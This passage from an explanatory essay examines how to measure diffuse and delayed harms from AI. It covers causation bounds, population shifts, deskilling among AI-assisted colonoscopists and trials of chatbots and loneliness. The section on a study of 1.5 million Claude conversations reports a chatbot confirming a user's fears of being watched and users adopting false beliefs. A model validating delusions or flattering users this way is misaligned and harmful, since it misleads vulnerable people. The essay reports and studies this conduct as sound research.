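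The figure would reach 100 percent only if the chatbot had caused all 132,000 emergencies and prevented all 120,000 that would otherwise have happened. This is implausible given what we know about psychiatry and chatbots, but the rates alone can't rule it out, because they would be the same either way.

More data would not narrow the range. *Bounding the Probability of Causation in Mediation Analysis* (2014) explains that the obstacle is the missing Y(0), as in the Williams case, and each additional patient would have the same gap. *From Statistical Evidence to Evidence of Causality* (2013) describes the probability as typically impossible to pinpoint from epidemiological data, "however extensive".

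Tian and Pearl (2013) prove in *Probabilities of Causation* that their bounds are the tightest possible without stronger assumptions, but that some assumptions can reduce the range to a single number. If users and non-users are otherwise alike and the chatbot never prevents an emergency, that number is exactly 9 percent. The second assumption is reasonable for asbestos but harder to justify for a product that people turn to for emotional support, because it might prevent some emergencies.

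Even for asbestos or radiation there is a further complication, which concerns timing. Greenland and Robins (1988), in *Conceptual Problems in the Definition and Interpretation of Attributable Fractions*, imagine a group of former soldiers exposed to radiation from a nuclear test. Over 20 years, 24 of them get leukaemia, when 18 would have been expected. The excess fraction is 6/24, or 25 percent. But two quite different biological stories fit these figures:

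1. The radiation caused mutations in six soldiers, who got leukaemia as a result, and did nothing to the other 18. It harmed a quarter of the patients.
2. The radiation brought on every case five years early. Six of the 24 would otherwise have fallen ill after the 20 years were up, and the other 18 would have fallen ill later within them. It harmed all 24.

Greenland and Robins use the term *etiologic fraction* for the share of cases in which the exposure played any causal part, including making the disease come sooner. It is 25 percent in the first story and 100 percent in the second, and they write that "larger numbers would do nothing to resolve this dilemma". Their most extreme example is rabies in Americans born in 1860. Rabies killed practically everyone who developed symptoms, but all of them would have died within 120 years anyway, so the excess fraction over that period is zero.

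Either explanation could apply to the chatbot. If it brought every emergency forward by about five weeks, roughly 12,000 emergencies would happen in its first year instead of its second. It would then have harmed all 132,000 patients slightly rather than 12,000 severely. For outcomes like this, Greenland and Robins suggest estimating the average healthy time people lose, which requires a good comparison group but no theory of how the exposure works.

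Individual cases are not hopeless, because the range comes from population rates alone. *Bounding the Probability of Causation in Mediation Analysis* shows how further information about a person, or about the steps between exposure and outcome, can improve it. Suppose the whole 10 percent rise came from 5 percent of users, say those with a history of psychosis, whose risk tripled from 10 to 30 in 100,000. For simplicity, this assumes they start with the same risk as everyone else. Among these 60 million people, 12,000 of the 18,000 emergencies, or two thirds, would be extra. Any emergency patient in the group would therefore more likely than not be a victim, a threshold that matters in many civil courts. A trial limited to such people would need only about 80,000 in each arm.

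A harm can be diffuse partly because nobody has worked out who is vulnerable. If 5 percent of people are vulnerable, identifying them would help researchers more than recruiting many more people at random. But there may be no such group, and a chatbot might raise everyone's risk by the same small amount.

### When everyone shifts a little

Loneliness, low mood and the habit of believing false claims come in degrees, unlike an emergency, which either happens or doesn't. A technology might slightly worsen these problems for everyone without making anyone noticeably worse.

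Geoffrey Rose, a British epidemiologist, argued in 1985 that what makes some members of a population fall ill may differ from what makes the illness common in that population. He also pointed out that many people at small risk can produce more cases than a few people at high risk. In data he cited on Down's syndrome, mothers under 30 had the lowest risk, but they had so many babies that they accounted for half the cases.

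A cause can explain little of the variation between individuals and still be linked to most of the cases in a population. Marmot's *Economic and social determinants of disease* gives the example of a study of British civil servants, in which age, smoking and employment grade together explained only 7 percent of the variation between individuals in lung cancer mortality, because most smokers do not die of lung cancer. Yet 95 percent of the lung cancer deaths were among smokers.

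A small shift in a population's average can cause a proportionally large change at the extremes. Suppose scores on some measure of mental health follow a normal distribution (a bell curve), and doctors count anyone more than two standard deviations worse than average as a case. (A standard deviation measures how widely scores are spread, and on an IQ test it is 15 points.) Then 2.28 percent of people are cases. If everyone gets worse by 0.1 standard deviations, the equivalent of 1.5 IQ points, the old cut-off is only 1.9 standard deviations from the new average, and 2.87 percent of people are beyond it. A change too small for any individual to notice would therefore produce about a quarter more cases, or about 7 million more among 1.2 billion people.

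The same shift has a larger proportional effect further from the mean, adding 16 percent to the number of people beyond one standard deviation, 26 percent beyond two and 38 percent beyond three. An investigator who looked only at the severe cases might conclude that something had gone badly wrong for a few people, but would find nothing that they had in common.

*The population mean predicts the number of deviant individuals* (1990) concludes that whole distributions move up and down together. It compared samples of adults from 52 populations in 32 countries and found that the correlation between a population's average and its share of extreme cases was 0.85 for blood pressure, 0.94 for body mass index, 0.97 for alcohol and 0.78 for salt. The conclusion is a reasonable reading for things like diet and drink, which people pick up from those around them. It doesn't show that a chatbot would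 have the same kind of effect, and a chatbot might well leave most people unaffected and badly affect a few.

Counting cases may also miss most of the damage. According to *Mental disorder and the strategies of prevention*, as much as three quarters of the social disability related to depression may occur in people whose symptoms are too mild to count as a case. Each person's burden is small, but the total is large because so many people are affected.

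For measurement, a shift in everyone is actually good news. The formula in *Statistical primer* for comparing two averages is

n = 2σ² × (z₁ + z₂)² ÷ (μ₁ − μ₂)²

where σ is the standard deviation and μ₁ and μ₂ are the averages. A shift of 0.1 standard deviations needs about 1,600 people in each group. Researchers who instead counted how many people had crossed the cut-off would need about 11,000, because a count of cases throws away everything the other scores reveal. So a study that gives everyone a graded test can detect harm that a study of diagnoses, let alone a database of incidents, would miss.

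The exception is an effect that widens the spread. If a chatbot made some people better and others worse, so that the standard deviation grew by 5 percent but the average did not change, the share of people beyond the old cut-off would rise to 2.84 percent, almost as much as in the first example. Comparing averages would not detect this effect.

### A million and a half conversations

In *Who's in Charge?*, Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) looked for both severe and mild effects on users in about 1.5 million consumer conversations with the chatbot Claude from 12 to 19 December 2025. Sharma and McCain worked at Anthropic, which makes Claude. One language model filtered out conversations with no obvious relevance, such as purely technical requests, and a stronger one rated the rest from "none" to "severe" on three scales. A conversation involves *reality distortion* if it could lead the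 user to false beliefs, *value judgment distortion* if the user hands over moral judgments to the chatbot, and *action distortion* if the user hands over personal decisions or lets the chatbot script them.

Severe potential for reality distortion appeared in 0.076 percent of conversations, or about 1 in 1,300. In a typical severe case, a user described being watched or followed and Claude replied with words like "CONFIRMED". Anthropic reports lower rates of severe potential for distorting value judgments (about 1 in 2,100) and actions (about 1 in 6,000). Sharma and colleagues calculate that if a chatbot with 100 million conversations a day behaved like Claude, about 76,000 of those conversations would have severe potential for reality distortion.

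These are rates of *potential* harm. Sharma and colleagues compare such a conversation to a visit to a doctor, who is in a position to mislead a patient even if she never does. They couldn't follow users after a conversation or see what those users truly valued. Anthropic says it "cannot directly confirm harm" from such snapshots.

Sharma and colleagues also looked for signs that the potential distortion had actually occurred, such as a user who acted on a false belief or wrote that they regretted sending a message Claude had drafted. They found signs of reality distortion in 0.048 percent of conversations and of action distortion in 0.018 percent. They think these are probably underestimates, since someone who regrets taking a chatbot's advice may never come back to say so. That seems right, but the signs don't show what users would have done without Claude. Some users ended relationships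 after Claude agreed with their suspicions, and a few of them might have done so anyway.

The rates are also so low that small rating errors would matter. In 1.5 million conversations, 0.076 percent is about 1,140. If the model wrongly rated one harmless conversation in 2,000 as severe, that would produce about 750 of them. There is no evidence that it made this many mistakes, and over 95 percent of its ratings in a validation test were within one level of a human's. But on a four-level scale, ratings that close can still include many errors, and Sharma and colleagues warn against treating their figures as precise. The figures also count conversations rather than people, so 76,000 conversations could come from 76,000 people or from a much smaller number who use the chatbot heavily.

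If Rose's argument applies here, the mild cases could matter more than the severe ones. Anthropic estimates that mild cases occur in between 1 in 50 and 1 in 70 conversations for each of the three scales. In one example, Claude fails to correct a mistaken statistic, which is too trivial for anyone to report. But at 100 million conversations a day, even 1 in 70 is about 1.4 million. Nobody knows whether these errors add up to a lasting change in what people believe or whether users forget them by the evening, and examining single conversations can't show which.

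Asking users wouldn't settle it either. In a separate set of over 500,000 conversations that users had rated, those with moderate or severe potential for distortion got a thumbs up more often than average, as did those in which users seemed to have adopted false beliefs. Like the woman who now accepts more false claims but rates her judgment as highly as ever, these users had noticed nothing wrong.

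Few outsiders can check any of this. Anthropic acknowledges that the analyses AI companies publish and the public datasets of conversations are not enough for independent research, and it has piloted a programme that let three outside institutions run their own studies of Claude's usage data. Access to conversations would make the measurements of potential harm more trustworthy. Measuring actual harm would also require data on outcomes for users and for similar people who don't use the chatbot.

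### More users, and enough non-users

As the number of users grows, a diffuse harm gets larger but also easier to detect. Suppose researchers could compare all 1.2 billion users in the hypothetical example with 1.2 billion similar people who didn't use the chatbot. They would expect 132,000 emergencies among the users and 120,000 among the others. Chance would typically shift the difference by about 500, so a gap of 12,000 would be unmistakable. A trial of 200,000 people would almost certainly miss the same added risk of 1 in 100,000 per user.

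But the size of the smaller group limits how small an effect the comparison can detect. If only a million comparable non-users remained, researchers would expect 100 emergencies among them, give or take about ten. At the users' rate there would be 110, so the effect would be no bigger than the random variation. The researchers would have roughly a one in six chance of detecting it, and adding another billion users would barely improve that chance. To reach the usual 80 percent power, they would need nearly 8 million non-users.

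Those people also have to be similar to the users in every other way that affects the outcome. Lonely people may be more likely both to use chatbots and to have a psychiatric emergency, in which case users could have a 10 percent higher rate even if the chatbot had no effect. A larger sample reduces random error but not this bias, so even a comparison of two billion people could give a very precise estimate that is wrong.

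In the extreme case, everyone is equally exposed, so there is no less-exposed group for comparison. Marmot repeats Rose's thought experiment in which every member of a population has smoked the same amount. Some would get lung cancer and others wouldn't, but a study of that population would never identify smoking as the cause.

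## Harms that appear years later: the case of lost skill

Even a comparison of users with many similar non-users will miss a harm that appears after researchers stop collecting data. Epidemiologists call the time between an exposure and its effect *latency*, and the period during which researchers track people *follow-up*.

Deskilling, the loss of an ability or the failure to acquire it because a tool does the work, may cause harm that appears years later. Much of the evidence comes from colonoscopy, in which a doctor passes a camera through the bowel to find and remove adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. AI tools can now mark suspected growths on the screen. If doctors who rely on the marks get worse at spotting adenomas themselves, they will miss more of them whenever the tool is off, and some of their patients will get cancer years later.

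### Follow-up that ends too soon

Corley, Jensen and colleagues (2014), in *Adenoma Detection Rate and Risk of Colorectal Cancer and Death*, searched the records of an American health care provider for cancers diagnosed between six months and ten years after a colonoscopy. They found 712. Half were diagnosed more than 39 months after the examination, so a three-year study would have missed more than half of them. The true delay is probably longer, because the researchers could follow the median patient for only 35 months and must have missed many of the slower cancers.

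HMP Global Learning Network's 2026 conference report, *AI-Assisted Colonoscopy Linked to Higher Adenoma Detection and Lower Interval CRC*, has this problem. Researchers compared over 1.5 million American patients from 2015–2019, before the AI tools arrived, with as many from 2022–2025, and found fewer cancers after colonoscopy in the later group. The result is encouraging, but nobody in the later group could have had more than about four years of follow-up, and the comparison also reflects everything else that changed between the two periods.

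AI products change much faster than cancers grow. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, found in 2026 that a leading model stays at the top for a median of about seven weeks. At that pace, the top model would change about seven times during a one-year study. Publication adds more delay. *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues, 2025) covers colonoscopies up to March 2022, several months before the release of ChatGPT.

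Studies of older AI tools can still be useful. People keep using models after better ones come out, and if doctors relax simply because a tool is marking the screen, the version may hardly matter. But a more accurate tool could make people rely on it more while making their own skill less important, so it isn't clear whether an old study overstates or understates the harm from a new product.

### Outcomes that stand in for later ones

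Researchers who can't wait ten years use a surrogate outcome, which is an early, measurable result that stands in for a later, more important one. In colonoscopy, the surrogate is usually the adenoma detection rate, the percentage of examinations in which the doctor finds at least one adenoma.

A study needs far fewer patients and much less time if it measures the detection rate instead of later cancers. Suppose 70 in 10,000 patients get cancer within ten years of a colonoscopy, and worse examinations would raise that to 84. By the formula that gave 33 million people for the chatbot trial, a study would need about 61,000 patients in each group, followed for ten years, to detect the increase. It would need only about 820 in each group to detect a fall in the detection rate from 28.4 to 22.4 percent, and the results would be ready as soon as a laboratory had examined the growths.

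A surrogate can be misleading even if it predicts the real outcome well. Heart attack survivors with many extra heartbeats are more likely to die, so in the 1980s doctors gave them drugs that suppress extra heartbeats. The Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial then found that patients taking two of these drugs died at more than twice the rate of those on a placebo.

The statistician Ross Prentice proposed a stricter condition in 1989. Let Z be the treatment, S the surrogate and T the outcome that matters. Besides predicting T, the surrogate must satisfy

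P(T | S, Z) = P(T | S)

A surrogate is valid if, once we know its result, knowing which treatment the patient had doesn't help us predict the final outcome. The surrogate failed this test for the heart drugs because they also affected survival in ways it didn't capture. Researchers can check a surrogate by running trials that measure both outcomes and seeing whether treatments that improve one also improve the other. This evidence doesn't exist yet for AI in colonoscopy. *Bridging the Precancerous Gap in Colorectal Cancer*, a review, notes that no randomised trial has shown that the tools reduce cancer cases or deaths.

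The detection rate may be a less reliable surrogate when the AI is on. Henry and East (2026), in *Artificial intelligence-supported polyp detection (CADe) at colonoscopy*, argue that the rate predicts cancer probably because it reflects how thoroughly a doctor inspects the bowel. A tool that points out more tiny adenomas already in view raises the rate without making the inspection more thorough. Patients whose doctor has a 35 percent detection rate with AI might therefore be less protected than patients whose doctor has the same rate without it, which would violate Prentice's condition. This concern is weaker when the AI is off, because the doctor then does all the looking.

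User ratings of chatbots are surrogates too. Denton, Davani and colleagues (2026) point out in *Alignment Myopia in Generative AI* that developers train models on what users prefer in the moment and assume this is a good guide to what benefits users over time. A student may well give a high rating to a chatbot that does her homework, even if she learns less as a result.

### Polish doctors with the AI switched off

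Budzyń and colleagues drew on a trial at four Polish clinics, which introduced an AI tool in November and December 2021 and from then on switched it on or off according to the date. They compared colonoscopies done without AI in the three months or so before the tool arrived with those done without AI in the three months after. They left out the first 100 colonoscopies at each clinic after the tool arrived, to give doctors time to get used to it. That left 1,443 examinations, 795 before and 648 after. The 19 doctors had each performed more than 2,000 colonoscopies and had an average of nearly 28 years' experience.

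The doctors found at least one adenoma in 226 of the 795 examinations before the tool arrived (28.4 percent) and in 145 of the 648 after (22.4 percent). The fall was 6.0 percentage points, with a 95 percent confidence interval of 1.6 to 10.5. Chance alone is unlikely to explain it, but the true fall could be fairly small or very large. Adjusting for patients' age and sex made little difference.

A more serious worry is that the patients changed. Poland suspended its bowel cancer screening programme on 1 January 2022, which freed the clinics to take more people from their waiting lists. The number of examinations, including those done with AI, rose from 795 to 1,382. The later patients may have had fewer adenomas. They were slightly younger, and younger people tend to have fewer, but more of them were men, who tend to have more. The adjustment can't rule out other differences, and for more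 than a third of patients the reason for the examination was unknown.

The results with AI make it more plausible that the later patients had fewer adenomas. After the tool arrived, the doctors found adenomas in 25.3 percent of the 734 examinations with it on and 22.4 percent of those with it off. Before it arrived, they had found them in 28.4 percent. An earlier randomised trial had found that the same tool raised detection by about a fifth, which would have brought 28.4 percent to about 34. If the later patients had fewer adenomas, both later rates would probably be low. Deskilling could also explain both, if doctors had become less careful even with the tool on. The difference between 25.3 and 28.4 percent is small enough to be chance, so this is weak evidence at best.

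The doctors may also have been rushed. In Science Media Centre's *expert reaction to observational study looking at detection rate of precancerous growths*, Venet Osmani, a professor of clinical AI, points to the near doubling of the workload and doubts that someone with 27 years of experience could lose a skill in three months. Zhou (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence in Colonoscopy*, notes that the study lacks withdrawal times, the time a doctor spends inspecting the bowel while removing the scope. Without them, it is hard to tell whether the doctors were hurrying or had lost skill.

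The fall was also uneven. It was largest at the two clinics with the highest initial rates, which could be regression to the mean, the tendency of unusually good results to be followed by more ordinary ones. By the paper's counts, about two thirds of the fall came from the five women among the 19 doctors, whose combined rate dropped from 37.5 to 22.4 percent. There is no obvious reason why AI would erode women's skills more than men's, and with so few doctors the pattern may be due to chance.

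If the effect is real, it also undermines trials of the tools. In a typical trial, doctors examine some patients with AI and others without. If using AI on Monday's patients makes a doctor less careful with Tuesday's, the group without AI does worse than it would have if the tool had never been introduced. This interference makes the tool look better than it is. In the Polish clinics, detection with AI was about three points higher than detection without it in the later period, but about three points lower than before the tool was introduced. Zhou thinks, reasonably, that it is hard to apply this to earlier trials without checking whether their doctors had used AI before.

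### Three years without a decline

Okumura, Kudo and colleagues (2025) reached the opposite conclusion in *Long-term impact of computer-aided adenoma detection*, a study at a single centre in Japan. From January 2021 to December 2023, only half of the centre's examination rooms had an AI tool. The researchers matched patients from the two kinds of room on their characteristics, which left 4,712 colonoscopies by 53 doctors. They tracked detection with a running total of how far results were above or below a set rate, which reveals gradual changes.

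Half of the matched colonoscopies, 2,356, took place without AI, so the data include doctors' unaided performance, which is needed to test for deskilling. Doctors who had found adenomas in at least 25 percent of examinations before the tool was introduced improved even when working without it, and the others showed no significant change. The first group's improvement is striking because regression to the mean should have lowered their results.

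Okumura's study is clearly stronger than Budzyń's on length, because three years is enough time for a skill to fade. No sudden change in the patients is known to have coincided with the tool's arrival. But the study covers one centre, the patients weren't randomised, and anything else that improved colonoscopy there over the three years could have hidden a loss of skill. *Long-term learning and not deskilling*, a favourable editorial on the results, also notes that the study left out beginners and that the team included developers of the AI system.

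Henry and East found in the same data that doctors detected about twice as many invasive cancers without AI as with it, 31 against 16, which might mean that the tool distracts them with trivial growths. In their *Reply to Henry and East*, the researchers answer that the numbers are small and that the cancers averaged about two centimetres across, so a tool that mostly helps with small growths would have made little difference. They attribute the gap to unmeasured differences between the patients. They may be right, but such differences could also have affected their main result.

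These studies don't settle whether AI makes experienced doctors worse at colonoscopy. *Bridging the Precancerous Gap in Colorectal Cancer* also mentions a prospective trial that found neither improvement nor decline, and *Augmentation or erosion?*, a wider review of AI and clinical reasoning, found direct evidence of deskilling only in the Polish study. Either no effect or a short dip in performance after the tool arrives, which careful clinics can avoid or reverse, would fit most of the evidence.

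### From missed adenomas to cancers

Suppose the Polish fall was real and AI caused it. The number of cancers it would lead to can be estimated from Corley and colleagues, who compared 136 doctors with detection rates from 7.4 to 52.5 percent. Each additional percentage point went with a 3 percent lower risk of later cancer (95 percent confidence interval 2 to 4 percent). A fall of six points therefore multiplies the risk by

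1 ÷ 0.97⁶ ≈ 1.20

If 70 in 10,000 patients would otherwise have got cancer within ten years, about 84 now will, an increase of 14. The 70 is illustrative but reasonable for these patients, because Corley and colleagues found 7.7 cases per 10,000 person-years, or about 77 per 10,000 patients over ten years.

These 14 people are statistical victims. They make up a sixth of the 84 cases (the excess fraction). Their records, like those of many of the other 70, would show that an experienced doctor examined them and found nothing. None of the 14 could show that the doctor would have found the adenoma if she had never used AI.

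The calculation may overstate the harm because it uses differences between doctors to estimate what happens when one doctor gets worse. Corley and colleagues note that doctors who find fewer adenomas may also remove them less completely. If so, part of the extra cancer risk among their patients comes from poor removal, and a doctor who only overlooks more adenomas would cause fewer cancers than the calculation implies.

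It also assumes that the missed adenomas were as dangerous as those usually missed by doctors with low detection rates. The Polish data give some reason to doubt this. The number of advanced adenomas, which are more likely to become cancer, was nearly the same in both periods, at 0.062 and 0.063 per colonoscopy. But the confidence interval runs from a fall of about half to a rise of about half, so this is weak evidence.

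Polish data on cancer also suggest a lower number. *Adenoma Detection Rates by Physicians and Subsequent Colorectal Cancer Risk* (Pilonis, Spychalski and colleagues, 2025) followed 485,615 people for a median of ten years after a screening colonoscopy. Among doctors whose detection rate started below 26 percent, those who improved had about 32 later cancers per 10,000 patients over ten years, against 41 for those who didn't. Above 26 percent, improvement made no clear difference. If detection matters only below that level, only 3.6 of the 6 points lost in the deskilling study count. But the Polish patients had been invited for screening, while those in the deskilling study came for diagnostic colonoscopies. In Corley's data, later cancer was more common after diagnostic colonoscopies (8.0 cases per 10,000 person-years) than after screening ones (5.0).

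The table shows how the answer changes with one assumption at a time, except in the last row, which changes two.

| Assumption | Extra cancers per 10,000 patients over ten years |
|---|---|
| Six-point fall, 3 percent per point, 70 expected cancers | 14 |
| Fall of 1.6 points (low end for Budzyń and colleagues) | 3 |
| Fall of 10.5 points (high end) | 26 |
| Risk changes by 2 percent per point (low end for Corley and colleagues) | 9 |
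| Risk changes by 4 percent per point (high end) | 19 |
| 27 expected cancers, as in Polish screening at a 26 percent detection rate | 5 |
| 27 expected cancers, and no effect above 26 percent | 3 |

If the fall came from a change in patients, there are no extra cancers. Otherwise there are probably between 3 and 26 for every 10,000 people these doctors examine without AI. In a country that does a million such examinations a year, even 3 per 10,000 would mean 300 extra cancers from each year's examinations, spread over the following decade.

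### Losing a skill, not learning it and not trying

A doctor may find fewer adenomas without AI because she has lost the ability to spot them, or because she still has it but doesn't look as hard. A trainee may find few because he never learned. The patient is equally badly off in each case, but the remedies are different. A doctor who has lost the skill needs retraining, and a trainee who never learned it needs training. A doctor who just isn't looking as hard may only need to know that the AI is off.

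Lack of effort is a good explanation for a fall within three months. Budzyń and colleagues suggest that doctors become "less motivated, less focused, and less responsible" without the AI, and they cite an experiment in which doctors got worse at detecting breast cancer when they merely expected AI support. *AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance* (Liu and colleagues, 2026) reports a similar effect in randomised experiments with 1,222 people. After about ten minutes of AI help with tasks such as maths problems, people working on their own did worse and gave up more often than those who had had no help. They are unlikely to have forgotten how to do maths in ten minutes, so this is best read as a change in willingness to persist. The experiments don't show whether the change lasts.

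van de Sande, Sleijfer and colleagues (2025), in a letter with the same title as the Polish study, offer a more benign version. They suggest that doctors who trust the tool to spot growths may put their attention into other things, such as exposing the whole surface of the bowel or deciding which growths matter. They call this skill reallocation and consider it unsafe only if hospitals fail to preserve the abilities that doctors need when the tool is off or wrong. It's a reasonable hypothesis, but the Polish study didn't measure those other things. In their reply, Budzyń and two co-authors describe their own work as hypothesis-generating and call for proper trials.

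Real loss of an established skill probably takes longer. Lenharo (2026), in *Is AI ruining our skills?*, describes accountants who had relied on an automated system (not an AI one) for more than a decade. When they lost access to it, they had forgotten how to do several routine tasks. Few studies of AI have lasted long enough to find anything similar. Ehsan and colleagues came closer in *From Future of Work to Future of Workers* (2026), which followed the use of AI in radiation oncology for a year. Measures of output improved, so anyone relying on them would have judged the tool a success, but the specialists reported that their own judgement was fading.

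Denton and colleagues cite that study as evidence that expertise eroded. This seems a little too strong, because people can misjudge their own abilities in either direction, and specialists who are worried about AI may notice lapses they would once have ignored. Testing them without the tool, before and after they started using it, would have been more convincing. Still, even a large loss of skill could not have been detected from their output, because the AI was contributing to it.

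The evidence that AI can stop people from learning a skill in the first place is better, because researchers can randomise learners and test them soon afterwards. Anthropic had 52 software engineers carry out a basic coding task, half of them with an AI assistant. Lenharo reports that the AI group averaged 50 percent on a quiz about what they had learned, while the others averaged 67 percent. The AI group did particularly badly at diagnosing errors in code, a skill people need to check AI-written code. The trial was small and used a single task, and a quiz straight afterwards can't show how the engineers would compare after a year of work.

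Bastani and colleagues (2025), in *Generative AI without guardrails can harm learning*, ran a larger experiment with nearly a thousand secondary school students in Turkey. Some practised maths with an ordinary chatbot, some with a version that gave hints designed by teachers, and some with neither. The ordinary chatbot raised practice scores by 48 percent, but on a later exam taken without AI, its users scored 17 percent lower than students who had practised with neither version. The version with hints raised practice scores by 127 percent and largely avoided the harm. Practice scores would therefore have been a poor surrogate measure of learning.

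In other settings, people seem to keep what AI has taught them. *Generative AI at Work* (Brynjolfsson, Li and Raymond, 2025) studied customer support staff who received suggested replies from an AI. When the system went down, staff who had been using it still resolved problems faster than they had before they first got it. *The implementation of computer-aided detection in an initial endoscopy training* (Orzeszko, Gach and colleagues, 2025) found that, among six Polish endoscopists, those who trained with AI later did better colonoscopies on their own. Six people are far too few to be conclusive, but the Japanese doctors who improved fit the same pattern.

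A plausible explanation for these differences is that people learn when the tool shows them good work that they then have to do themselves, but not when it does the work for them. A support worker reads a good reply and decides whether to send it, and an endoscopist sees a mark around a growth she had overlooked. The student with the ordinary chatbot could copy the answer. But this explanation was made to fit a handful of studies, and it doesn't obviously predict what happened to the experienced doctors in Poland, who saw the same kind of marks.

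### If the tool is always there

Many people can no longer do long division or find their way across a city with a paper map, and few of them seem worse off for it. One might say the same about colonoscopy. If AI is always available and finds more adenomas than an unaided doctor, it doesn't matter to patients how well the doctor could do without it, so on the counterfactual account the doctor's loss of skill hasn't harmed them.

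This is right as far as it goes, but it depends on how often the tool is available. Suppose it raises the detection rate by g points when it is on, compared with the time before anyone had it, and deskilling lowers the rate by l points when it is off. If the tool is on for a share a of examinations, average detection improves only if

a × g > (1 − a) × l, or a > l ÷ (g + l)

Zhou cites a pooled analysis of 44 randomised trials in which doctors using AI found adenomas in 44.7 percent of patients, compared with 36.7 percent without it, a gain of 8 points. If detection falls by 6 points when the tool is off, as in Poland, the tool would have to be on at least 43 percent of the time to offset the loss. If the unaided doctors in the pooled trials had already lost 6 points to deskilling, the real gain is only 2 points, and the tool would have to be on at least 75 percent of the time. If the Polish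 figures are taken at face value, AI-assisted detection was lower than detection before the tool was introduced, so even having it on all the time would not offset the loss. These calculations may still overstate the tool's benefit, because many of the additional adenomas it finds are tiny.

Hospitals can't guarantee that the AI tool will always be available. In the Science Media Centre's round-up, the computer scientist Catherine Menon mentions cyber-attacks and compromised IT systems. A doctor might also move to a clinic that doesn't have the tool. Zhou's hospital, for example, decided not to keep one after a three-month trial found no benefit.

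A second problem is that using the tool well takes some of the skill that it may erode. The AI can mark only what the camera shows, so the doctor still has to expose the folds of the bowel. The doctor also has to notice when a mark is wrong. Denton and colleagues argue more generally that people need expertise to supervise AI and correct its output. The calculator is a poor comparison because it practically never makes mistakes, so people who can't do long division rarely need to check it. The objection that people can safely lose a skill once a tool does the work is much stronger for tools like calculators than for one that overlooks some cancers.

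Someone might also value being good at her job, or being able to think a problem through, and count the loss of that ability as a harm even if no patient suffers. Her view would fit Feinberg's list of interests. But most of the harm to other people depends on events that may not have happened yet, such as a long outage or an error that nobody can catch. A hospital that sees no ill effects from deskilling for ten years may just not have had a serious failure in that time.

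## Long-term mental-health effects of chatbots

The most severe mental-health harms that people blame on chatbots are easy to see. PhillyVoice's *AI chatbot companions could be making adults more lonely, new study finds* (2026) mentions several lawsuits against Character.AI, a service where people design and talk to chatbot characters. One concerns a boy who attacked his parents after using it, and another concerns a boy who died by suicide. A psychotic episode tends to leave hospital records and a chat log. A court may struggle to decide whether a chatbot caused any of these events, but it knows who was involved and when they happened.

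Suppose a woman sees her friends a little less each year because she takes her worries to a chatbot. After ten years she is isolated and perhaps depressed. She can't say when it began, and over those years she also moved house, had a child and changed jobs, any of which could explain it. She likes the chatbot, so she has little reason to suspect it. To find an effect like this, researchers would have to compare many users with similar people who don't use chatbots, and follow both groups long enough for the isolation to develop. Most existing experiments lasted between one and four weeks.

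### Trials lasting a few weeks

*How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use* (Fang, Liu et al., 2025) describes a four-week trial in which 981 adults talked to ChatGPT for at least five minutes a day. Researchers from MIT and OpenAI randomly assigned them to nine groups, each combining one format (text, a neutral voice or a more expressive voice) with one type of topic (personal, impersonal or freely chosen). The assigned conditions had no significant effect on loneliness, contact with other people, emotional dependence on the chatbot or compulsive use.

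An early version of the paper reported that people assigned to a voice ended up slightly less lonely than people assigned to text, once the analysis adjusted for how long each person had talked. But the assignment affected how long they talked, which averaged 4.4 minutes a day with text and 6.2 with the expressive voice. Adjusting for something the treatment has changed can undo the benefit of randomising, because people who talk for six minutes by text may differ from people who talk for six minutes by voice.

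Participants could talk for longer than five minutes. Those who did were lonelier at the end of the month, more dependent on the chatbot and less sociable, even after adjusting for their levels at the start. Heavy use may have caused this, but a bad month might also lead someone to both talk to a chatbot more and feel lonelier. The heaviest user averaged only 28 minutes a day, so the trial provides little evidence about people who talk to chatbots for hours.

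The trial also couldn't measure the effect of having a chatbot, because every group used one, just as everyone smokes in Rose's thought experiment. Average loneliness fell slightly over the four weeks, but Fang and colleagues acknowledge that this could be due to the season rather than ChatGPT. *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships* (Kirk, Davidson and colleagues, 2025) similarly varied how strongly an AI sought a relationship with its users over 20 sessions. Comparing a warm chatbot with a cold one can help a company decide how friendly to make its product, but it doesn't show how people would have fared without either.

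*A Longitudinal Randomized Control Study of Companion Chatbot Use* (Guingrich and Graziano, 2025) assigned 183 people to spend at least ten minutes a day for 21 days either chatting with Replika, a companion chatbot, or playing word games as a control. It found no significant overall effect on social health or relationships.

This is evidence against a large effect but not against a small one. If the groups were about equal in size, the usual formula for comparing two averages gives the trial an 80 percent chance of detecting a difference of 0.4 standard deviations, but only about a 10 percent chance of detecting one of 0.1. Adjusting for each person's initial loneliness might lower the 0.4 to 0.2, but the trial would probably still miss small effects. An average effect near zero could also result from opposite effects on different people. In the Replika group, those who saw the chatbot as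 more humanlike reported that it had a greater impact on their relationships, but the score counted good and bad impacts alike.

*Do Personal AI Conversations Reduce Loneliness?* (Fréget, Reshef and Senik, 2026) reports a much larger French trial that found harm. The researchers asked one group to have at least one personal conversation a day with an AI tool of their choice for 28 days, while a control group carried on as usual. The trial had 12,365 participants, according to *Talking to a bot might feel good in the moment* (Osmonbekov, 2026). Compared with the control group, those who talked to AI became lonelier, less satisfied with their lives and lower in mood, and they ate dinner alone more often. Yet on average they rated their conversations as more pleasant than the control group did.

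This is the best evidence that personal conversations with AI can make people lonelier, because participants were assigned at random and the control group wasn't told to use AI. But the effect may be very small. In its preregistered plan, *Generative AI Use and Loneliness* (2026), the team calculated that the trial could detect a difference of 0.06 standard deviations, so a statistically significant result could be far too small for any participant to notice. Participants also knew which group they were in and reported their own loneliness. And the trial can't separate the effect of AI from the effect of dwelling on one's personal life every day. Fréget told Osmonbekov that an AI conversation might sometimes prolong rumination, but a diary might do that too.

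### Relief from loneliness

Some experiments, by contrast, have found that chatbots can reduce loneliness. De Freitas, Uguralp and colleagues (2024), in *AI Companions Reduce Loneliness*, tested chatbots with different personalities. According to Knowledge at Wharton's *Can an AI Chatbot Be Your Friend?*, a chatbot instructed to be useless had no effect on loneliness, and one that was helpful but not empathetic reduced it a little. A friendly, empathetic one reduced it about as much as talking to another person did, after a single 15-minute conversation. The relief recurred when people had such a conversation every day for a week. The useless chatbot's lack of effect would be hard to explain if people were only saying what they thought the researchers wanted to hear.

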